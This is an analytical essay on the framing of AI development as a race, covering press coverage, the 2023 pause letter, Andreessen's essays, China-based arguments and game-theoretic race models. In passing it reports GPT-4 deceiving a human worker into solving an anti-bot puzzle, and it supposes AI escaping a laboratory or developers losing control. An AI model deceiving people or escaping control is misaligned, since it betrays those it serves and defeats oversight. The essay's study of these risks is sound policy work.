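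Legislators would hear more from industry than from anyone else even if every group talked in the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and finds that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Reporters who covered those hearings had mostly industry witnesses to quote.

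### Why a contest makes a convenient story

A contest gives a reporter named characters who want the same thing, which is hard to get from a story about training data. The names alone cannot explain why a reporter would choose the contest, because almost any business story about AI includes well-known names. AI companies made up 41% of the organisations named in Gold Rush articles, an even larger share than in articles about competition.

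Rankings probably explain more of why reporters present AI as a contest. Political reporters have long covered elections by writing about who is ahead in the polls and which tactics the campaigns are trying, a habit that scholars call horse-race coverage. A new poll gives them a story on deadline, and they do not have to judge whether a candidate's tax plan would work. Similarly, leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on standard tests, let a reporter write that one company has overtaken another without working out whether either model is safe.

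AI leaderboards differ from election polls, which measure the choice voters will make in a contest with a date and a winner. A leaderboard shows which model does best on certain tests this month, which is weak evidence of how close any company is to AGI. Contest stories about science also predate the AI boom, since a 2009 list of frames in science debates that Graves-Sandriman cites already included "conflict/strategy". The counts of AI news do not record how many contest stories relied on a ranking, so this explanation for contest coverage remains an analogy.

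New models also give reporters a fresh result to cover every few weeks. Zai and colleagues describe public debate about AI as largely "event-driven", set off by events rather than by an election campaign or a parliamentary timetable. ChatGPT's launch was the clearest case, and reporters could easily present the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model in January 2025 as a change in the lead. But an event need not produce a contest story. The sharpest change that Ryazanov and colleagues measured after ChatGPT was the growth in warnings. Critics can create events too. The Killer Robots frame peaked in 2015, when a campaign against autonomous weapons was seeking press coverage.

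Of the four explanations, reliance on company sources is the easiest to test, at least up to 2020. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research finding that British and American reporters favoured AI experts from industry over those from universities, and that the ten most cited AI researchers took up 70% of the space. If journalists were copying the race frame from companies, it should be at least as common in press releases as in journalism. But Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame in about 1% of the AI items on PR Newswire, compared with roughly 3% at both Forbes and the New York Times. The comparison is imperfect, because most press releases announce a product and companies have no reason to mention a rival in them, but it suggests that journalists and the people they interviewed added much of the race frame themselves.

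## 2023 onward: how slowing down came to be described as a failure to act

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. By the end of the year, prominent opponents of such proposals were arguing that a slowdown would let China dominate the world and would kill people whom AI could have saved.

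### The six-month pause

The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, liability rules and ways to track large pools of computing power. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, though the letter gave no method for verifying the pause. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Research on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue.

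The letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and three researchers at DeepMind, according to The Decoder. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among them, and the total number of signatures later passed 31,000. Pranksters had added false names to the early list after the letter leaked. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing.

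The institute answered its critics within days, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Some said the letter fed hype about AGI, and the institute replied that it might be wrong about AGI but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Others said the letter drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination, which the institute said it also took seriously. A third objection, that other countries would catch up, outlasted the others. The institute replied that nobody wins by building an AI they cannot control, and that six months is too short for a rival to catch up.

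That last reply is hard to reconcile with the same document's answer on what six months could achieve, where the institute conceded that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer". A pause long enough to produce the rules might therefore lose the lead unless rivals joined it.

The Future of Life Institute agreed with its opponents that a race was under way. Its March 2023 open letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and gave this as a reason to pause training of the most powerful systems, but no major developer paused.

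### Andreessen's two essays

In 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, published two essays against slowing down. He told an interviewer that he wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had arrived in Washington (quoted in Shin, 2023).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compared alarm about AI to earlier moral panics over electric lighting and cars. He argued that AI is code that people own and control, so it is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and kill anyone. He sorted supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The names come from US Prohibition, which devout Christians campaigned for and which made illegal alcohol sellers rich. He counted professional AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers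 because they "are paid to be doomers". The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology, and why those people were missing from the history of panics.

Andreessen ended by arguing that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (discussed in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He wrote that China's leaders see AI as a tool for controlling their population and intend to spread that use worldwide. He concluded that the West should aim for "absolute global dominance", and the essay's closing words included "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

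In July, Andreessen described how this argument worked on officials. He said he had two different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman, 2023). In the first, the official wanted to damage the technology companies, but once China came up, the official wanted them to succeed. Andreessen named nobody and has an interest in the argument, so his account is weak evidence that officials changed any decision, though it is better evidence that he knew the argument's value when he used it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, listened to him and had invited him to a forum on AI that October.

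China matters much less in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. Andreessen wrote there that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, but his main argument against slowing down was medical. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In June he had already described the development of AI as a moral obligation, and on this view someone who slows it down fails in a duty.

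In a section of the manifesto called "The Enemy", Andreessen said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "de-growth" among the names for a campaign "against technology and against life". 404 Media connected this language to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and he named two of the movement's anonymous leaders among the manifesto's "patron saints". E/acc members call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

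Both labels cover people who want very different things. "Decel" can mean a signatory of the pause letter who uses AI every day and wants six months of safety work, or someone who wants the whole economy to shrink. Opponents can then argue against shrinking the economy and believe they have answered the case for a pause.

### Two different costs of delay

Andreessen argued that delay would let a rival shape the future, and that it would withhold benefits, such as cures, from people who need them. People often treat these two arguments as one.

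The argument about the rival starts from the fact that a country can stop only its own developers. If the United States pauses and China does not, China gains the ground the United States loses, and a lead in a technology that helps to improve itself may be impossible to win back. A government that already uses AI for surveillance would then set the terms for everyone else. Even a small chance of permanent domination by a dictatorship is a very serious risk. The argument is strongest when the rival is close behind, the pause is long and only one side observes it. It is much weaker if both sides pause and each can check on the other.

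The argument that slowing down would delay AI's benefits does not depend on there being a rival. People die every day of diseases that medicine will probably be able to cure eventually, and finding the cures sooner would save those who would otherwise die in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. If he is even roughly right, a delay of just a few months matters a great deal. An agreement with China to pause would not answer this argument, because a worldwide pause would delay the cures for everyone.

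The number of deaths a pause would cause depends on figures nobody knows, but the calculation is simple. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year and a six-month pause delays this by the full six months. The pause then leads to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill 16,000 times as many, so the pause saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than one in 16,000. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths, the threshold rises to about one in 530. Someone who thinks a pause would do nothing for safety, or would make disaster more likely, should still reject it, however few deaths the delay would cause. The argument therefore shows that a pause needs a real safety benefit to justify it, but leaves open whether a pause could have one.

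The arguments that a pause would hand China the lead and that it would delay cures for years also weaken each other. If China would build the same systems a few months later anyway, an American pause would delay cures by only a few months, provided that China shared them. A delay of years would imply that no rival is close behind. Someone who makes both arguments could reply that China would keep the benefits to itself, but that is a further claim and needs its own support.

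### Deaths from delay, and a world nobody sees

Andreessen could call delay murder because he treated a pause as something people do and continued development as something that simply happens. Continuing is also a choice, since people buy the chips and schedule each training run. If those who delay a cure are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then those who rush out a badly tested system are also responsible for the preventable deaths it causes.

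Counting the harm caused by delay is reasonable, and medicine regulators have to do it whenever patients are waiting for a drug. But Andreessen's rule counts only that harm, which is a fallacy. He objected to the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe, and he blamed it for holding back nuclear power. He had a point, because cautious people often make the opposite mistake and ignore the harm caused by delay.

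An article in Fortune (2023) replied to the manifesto by questioning whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The pause letter did not explicitly call for this. But the reply only partly succeeds, because the general systems the letter would have paused might turn out to be the ones medical researchers need most.

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had slowed down. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, his adviser David Sacks said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". No one can compare what followed with what would have happened if the order had stayed in force. Arguments for slowing down have the same problem. No laboratory paused after the pause letter, so the institute's claim that six months was too short for rivals to catch up was never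 tested.

This argument becomes a fallacy only when people treat the lack of a refutation as proof, since every large policy decision has an alternative that no one gets to observe. The best reply is to ask for a forecast in advance of how far a rival would get during a pause of a given length, and what an observer would see if the forecast were wrong. Similar cases help a little. The institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Biotechnology grew enormously afterward, which makes Asilomar a good example of a pause that did not end a field, though the scientists there were not competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

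### Every report about China becomes a reason to hurry

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed far better than many Americans had expected. Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had therefore been right to remove restrictions by revoking Biden's order. A few months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would one day wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. In these two cases, both described by Transformer, a rival's success and its apparent inattention were each used as a reason to move faster.

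Sacks and Aschenbrenner are different people with different views, and neither contradicted himself. The trouble starts when a listener adds up the two pieces of news as if each strengthened the case for speed. The rules of probability do not allow this. Let *H* be the claim that hurrying is right, and suppose that the rival must be either strong or weak:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | strong) × P(strong) + P(*H* | weak) × P(weak)

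Before any news about a rival arrives, the probability that hurrying is wise is the average of its probabilities after the two possible reports, weighted by how likely each report is. An average cannot be lower than both of its inputs, so if news of a strong rival makes hurrying look wiser, news of a weak rival must make it look less wise.

A person can believe without contradiction that moving fast is worthwhile whatever a rival does, and in some contests it is. But that belief is about the benefits of speed, and no report from Beijing supports it. If no news about China would justify going slower, then China's progress is not the reason for hurrying, and people who cite it should give their real reason.

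### The safer winner

Altman's argument for beating Google to AGI also has a national version. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to the best chips. The argument is that democracies should hurry because they would be the safer winners.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes how this framing spreads as each company justifies its speed by pointing to someone who might be less careful, whether China, a competitor that releases its models openly, or an obscure laboratory. "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness," he writes. He also calls Anthropic's safety work "elaborate safety theatre", but offers little evidence beyond the fact that the company competes, which doesn't prevent it from doing useful safety research.

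The argument is sound provided that the developer is more careful than its rivals, by enough to matter, and that its own speed does not push them to go faster. A careful laboratory that shortens everyone's schedule by a year may do more harm than its care prevents. The more basic problem is that every developer can claim to be the most careful, and at most one can be right. Outsiders cannot judge the claim unless they can compare the companies' tests, security and past conduct, so the best reply is to ask for that comparison. A developer that refuses is asking to be trusted on its own word, though it has the most to gain from being believed.

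### Inevitability

If AGI is certain to arrive, objecting to it is pointless. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how the heads of two leading developers convey that certainty. Scholars use "imaginary" as a noun for a shared public vision of a desirable future. Barkett compares *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about 10,000 words long, with *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words that Altman published in September 2024.

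Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then makes sweeping prophecies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
- The author presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then the path to the Intelligence Age.
- The author admits a risk and at once explains why progress will overcome it.
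- The author describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like his own, while saying nothing about competitors, revenue or investors.

On this reading, the essays don't argue against a slower or more public way of developing AI because they never raise the possibility. Barkett adds that both writers say stopping would mean continued suffering among the world's poorest, which puts the burden of proof on critics. This is Andreessen's argument in gentler language, though Barkett mentions it without tracing it closely through the texts.

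Barkett's analysis is persuasive about what the essays leave out but less persuasive about inevitability. Altman wrote that compute, energy and "human will" pave the path, and an outcome that depends on will is not quite inevitable. In the sentence of his that Barkett relies on most, Amodei wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about politics, in which AI is a way to get there sooner. Barkett also acknowledges that a study of two essays cannot show how readers interpreted them, so under the grades of evidence set out earlier, it counts as evidence of use.

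In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman had called AI all but unstoppable. That belief is reasonable if many groups can build AGI cheaply and in secret, but much less so while the largest systems need enormous data centres and a few suppliers make the chips. Even if somebody will eventually build AGI, they need not do so by a given year or without outside tests. The pause letter lists human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes as technologies that societies have held back, although neither promised anything like the profits of AI. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, replied that optimists should work for a good future rather than just declare it inevitable.

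The claim that AI is inevitable also conflicts with the charge of murder, because critics can be guilty of deaths from delay only if they can delay AI.

### Critics as helpers of China

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. The next month Sanders held a panel at the Capitol called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests included two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance.

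The attacks were mostly about the guests. Transformer, whose main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, reports that conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

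Lilla Nora Kiss made the fullest version of the case in The Washington Times in June 2026. She cited estimates that China was only three to six months behind, and concluded that with so small a gap, "U.S. hesitation is a strategic advantage for China". She saw a contradiction in Chinese institutions speeding up AI while Chinese experts warned American politicians against it.

This argument is partly fair. China probably does gain if only the United States stops building data centres, and supporters of Sanders's bill need an answer to that. Foreign governments also run influence campaigns, and evidence that one had secretly paid for a panel would be a good reason to check the panel's factual claims more carefully. But it is a fallacy to infer that a warning is false because it suits China, or to treat everyone who repeats it as an accomplice.

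The contradiction Kiss describes also exists in America, where companies speed up while experts warn against it. Few people conclude that Bengio's or Russell's warnings are part of a plot by the companies to mislead Beijing. Sanders's panel was about cooperation that would limit both countries, so showing that a one-sided halt would help China does not rebut it.

The AI Now Institute argues that the race framing protects companies from rules of every kind by making calls for accountability look harmful to the national interest. Advocates of safety rules in China face similar suspicion. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. But accusations like those against Sanders do not rule out every alternative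 to racing. Within about a week of his panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead.

### When the case for slowing down cannot be tested

Andreessen asked people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis is, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. These are good questions. He could have asked them about his own claim that *any* deceleration causes deaths, but his opponents should still answer them.

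The pause letter called for rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In court, a jury can apply that standard to a past event and decide which doubts are reasonable. Nobody has that role for a future AI system, and a determined critic can always think of another way for it to fail. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold for either condition and names no body to decide whether they have been met. A supporter could therefore defend the ban indefinitely without having to dismiss any evidence as irrelevant.

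People can also argue for a pause whatever existing models do. If a model does harm, they can cite the harm as evidence of danger, and if it does none, they can say the danger lies in the next model. They may be right about the next model, since a more capable system may behave differently. But treating both results as support for a pause is the same mistake as treating both a strong China and a weak China as reasons to hurry.

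Advocates of a pause can do better, and in places the institute did. It suggested a limit based on the computation used in a training run, which an auditor can measure. It also cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep machines out, a finding other researchers can try to repeat. But it did not list the results that would persuade it to let training resume.

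## When racing is the better choice and when it is not

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both believe that very powerful AI could go disastrously wrong, and both want the United States and its allies to build it first. These views are consistent, because a country that fears a technology may still do better by racing for it if losing is bad enough and the added danger from racing is small enough. Simple mathematical models show where those thresholds lie, but people who accept the models can still disagree about whether to race.

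### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, while also raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis, according to Lawfare. He argues, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would accelerate every branch of science and technology, giving their owner a decisive military advantage. In his view, China is still in contention, and a Chinese victory could lead to a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

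Aschenbrenner expects that aligning such systems, or making them act as their designers intend, will be difficult but probably possible. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he argues that only a healthy lead would give democracies a margin of error during the most dangerous period. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead "to get safety right". If the United States were a year ahead when its best system started to misbehave, it could stop for six months to fix the fault and still finish first, which it could not do with a one-month lead. Aschenbrenner also wants Washington to use its lead to set up an international regime against the spread of superintelligence.

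Amodei's "entente" strategy would have democracies seek "robust military superiority", a phrase quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis. They would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and might arrive by 2026 or 2027. If China could buy that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one.

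Export controls lengthen a lead without requiring any American developer to work faster. Someone who wants American companies to slow down could therefore support the controls for the same reason Amodei does, although the controls may also convince China that it is in a race.

Another argument for speed comes from safety research. As *Against racing to AGI* explains, researchers often can't tell whether results from weak systems will hold for stronger ones, and they hope that capable AI will do much of the safety work. If so, slowing AI development would also slow progress on safety.

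Mateusz points out that racing may be unwise even if the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries will react. Advocates of racing have to show that it beats every other policy after rivals have responded. The United States could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither country had raced.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

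A less capable team can therefore win by being less careful. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1 and beats a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.9, which scores −0.1. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

How much safety a team gives up depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating anyone if it expects a rival's success to be terrible.

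Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows how capable any of them is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *µ* increases it, because differences in skill then matter more and cutting corners gains less.

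Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

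Surprisingly, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. However, if both enmity and *µ* are low, it is safer for each team to know every team's strength than to know only its own. If teams know only their own strength and *µ* is high, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

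When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could drop its own precautions, overtake it and be better off. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can be used to improve safety holds in the model, since a larger lead allows more safety. But enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.3 when *e* = 1, which means a 70% chance of disaster, but it can be completely safe when *e* = 0.3.

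In this model, talk about a race can therefore be dangerous even if it is entirely true. A politician who persuades American developers that a Chinese victory would end freedom raises *e*, and a public ranking of AI models shows each developer how close its rivals are. The model is crude, though, because its teams can achieve complete safety, which no real developer can, and one team's safety work never helps another.

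### An example with two countries

The following invented example includes the choice to hold back. Two countries each decide whether to race. Winning safely is worth 10 and losing safely −10. If both hold back, each gets 5. A catastrophe costs each of them 100, whoever causes it. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each wins half the time, so a safe race between the two is worth 0 on average. Let *p1* be the chance of catastrophe if one country races and *p2* the chance if both do. The expected values are:

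- Racing alone: 10 × (1 − *p1*) − 100 × *p1*
- Holding back while the rival races: −10 × (1 − *p1*) − 100 × *p1*
- Both racing: 0 × (1 − *p2*) − 100 × *p2*

For example, if *p1* is 2%, racing alone is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, and holding back while the rival races is worth −9.8 − 2 = −11.8.

| *p1* and *p2* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
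| 2% and 5% | 5 | 7.8 | −5 | −11.8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% and 15% | 5 | −1 | −15 | −19 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% and 25% | 5 | −1 | −25 | −19 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are lowest, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets −5 instead of the 5 it would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back gains even more by racing.

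At 10% and 15%, the two countries are in a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Holding back is now best if the rival holds back, and racing is best if the rival races, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, racing is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to race.

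If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one country racing and 25% with two, a country should hold back even if it knows that its rival is racing. Joining the race would add 15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and an even chance of winning is not worth that added risk.

Suppose losing is worth −50 instead of −10, because the winner would impose a dictatorship. In the last row, holding back against a racing rival is then worth −55 and joining the race −40, so joining is better. In the middle row, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 21% likely to race, down from 60%. But racing against a rival who is certain to hold back is still worth −1, compared with 5 for restraint. Fear of losing can justify joining a race, or starting one out of suspicion, but not starting one against a country known to be holding back. So if two governments each believe that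 losing would be unbearable and that the other is probably racing, they can end up in a race that neither wanted.

Whether racing is the better choice also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. In this example it is only ten times as bad as a safe loss, and racing against a restrained rival is better when *p1* is below about 4.5%. Scoring human extinction as −10,000 lowers that limit to about 0.05%.

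Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made a similar argument with different numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She began with an arms race in which every player wants to race. When she added a 50% chance that building the technology destroys everything, the players did best by copying each other. When destruction was nearly certain, no player had a reason to build it. In *Time* in 2023, she explained that the winner may be the AI itself.

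In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes whether companies and countries are racing, which many people consider obvious, from whether racing is in their interest. She imagines cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns nothing about its own horse by watching its neighbours pull theirs.

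An advocate of racing can reply that a neighbour's horse is dangerous whether it holds treasure, which would make the neighbour stronger, or hostile soldiers, who might not stop at the neighbour's walls. A superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Americans whether or not America had raced. This is a good reply, and it means that once a rival is racing, the *extra* risk from a second racer matters most. In the example with a safe loss at −10 and *p1* at 10%, joining the race is worthwhile if it adds less than nine percentage points to the risk.

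### How long a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that there is anything to win. The space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but they see no such point in AI. They think a country could secure a lasting win only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They write that politicians should say so if that is what they mean by winning.

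They also argue that going faster speeds up rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which took the same approach. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, and Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

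Some technologies do not leak in this way. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to enormous factories and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. But AI depends on chips made with those machines, so Amodei could cite the same examples in favour of export controls.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage probably depends on the size of the lead. An AI at "level 30" might overwhelm a country with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29. Keeping a rival that far behind would require much better security. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-point scale, where five means it can stop the best-resourced states. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may close most of the gap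 at once.

Aschenbrenner agrees about security and wants much more of it. His case for racing also doesn't depend on a finish line if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly. A four-month delay meant little in 2024, but it could matter a great deal if a year's progress took a month. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will speed up this way, since returns in technology usually diminish and AI needs electricity and hardware that software can't produce. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, think AI coding tools may already show the early stages of this self-improvement.

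The finish-line objection works well against people who use the race to oppose ordinary regulation, since a short lead in a competitive market isn't worth much danger. If a safe win in the example is worth only 3 and a safe loss −3, holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, even at the lowest risks in the table, though only by a small margin if the rival races. The objection is inconclusive against Aschenbrenner, because nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer him better by arguing that the very fast self-improvement that would make winning valuable is also when developers are most likely to lose control, and then no country would have the advantage.

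### What a leader does with its lead

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American lead would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack first, and then force China to accept its safety rules without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. The plan depends on American leaders using the lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

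Racing also reduces the time available for safety research, even before any developer has a lead it could use for that research. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if racing doubles the speed of development, each model is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it. This partly answers the argument that safety research needs advanced models, because researchers also need time with them. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when its model fails one. Legislatures and treaty negotiators won't speed up to match the faster development.

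Advocates of racing can accept all this and still argue that time for safety work is worth more late in the race than early on. Six months of work with the help of nearly superhuman AI might achieve more than several years of work today. That is plausible, but the leader would have to stop at the right moment, which would require knowing how far ahead it was. AI capabilities, unlike missiles, are hard to count, and a leader that can't measure its lead will be afraid to use any of it for safety work. A government's promise to pause would be more convincing if it had announced in advance how many months it would give up and which test results would make it stop.

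Grace's most unusual argument is that a country can sometimes do more good by helping the other side to be safe than by beating it. In one of her 2022 models, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. The opponent works only on speed. The first player has an even chance of winning if it does the same, but is certain to lose if it works only on safety. Unsafe AI brings a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent is slightly more likely to misuse a victory. Even so, the expected outcome is better if the first player works only on safety, because the winning opponent is then half as safe as it could be instead of completely unsafe.

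Grace says that the models behind these numbers "probably aren't very good". The people she argues with reply that a rival may ignore the safety research and may have worse values. But a rival usually has good reason to use such research, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

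### Agreements that someone can check

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum follow their own argument through a series of payoff tables. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
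| Cooperation and deterrence can work | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a stag hunt, but the row above it does not favour restraint. In that row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the final step, where the payoff from shared restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the two countries can cooperate and deter each other from racing.

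The racers' main reply is that a country that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it gets the worst result in the table, and AI agreements are hard to verify. Both papers against racing accept that this is a serious problem. Inspectors can find a huge data centre fairly easily, but better algorithms will let developers do more with less hardware, and perhaps spread the work over many small sites. Inspections may also expose commercial or military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that, beyond severe economic sanctions, there are few concrete proposals for punishing a major power that cheats.

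But inspection does not have to be perfect. In the invented example's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 7.8 to a country and shared restraint is worth 5, so a country gains 2.8 by cheating. If inspectors catch the cheating early, the other country starts racing too and the cheater gets −5. Cheating is then worse than restraint on average if the chance of early detection is above about 22%. Inspection deters cheating only if the prize is modest. If a safe win is worth 100, even an open race is worth about 38 to each country, far more than restraint, so inspectors alone will deter neither country. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes victory more attractive and agreements harder to keep.

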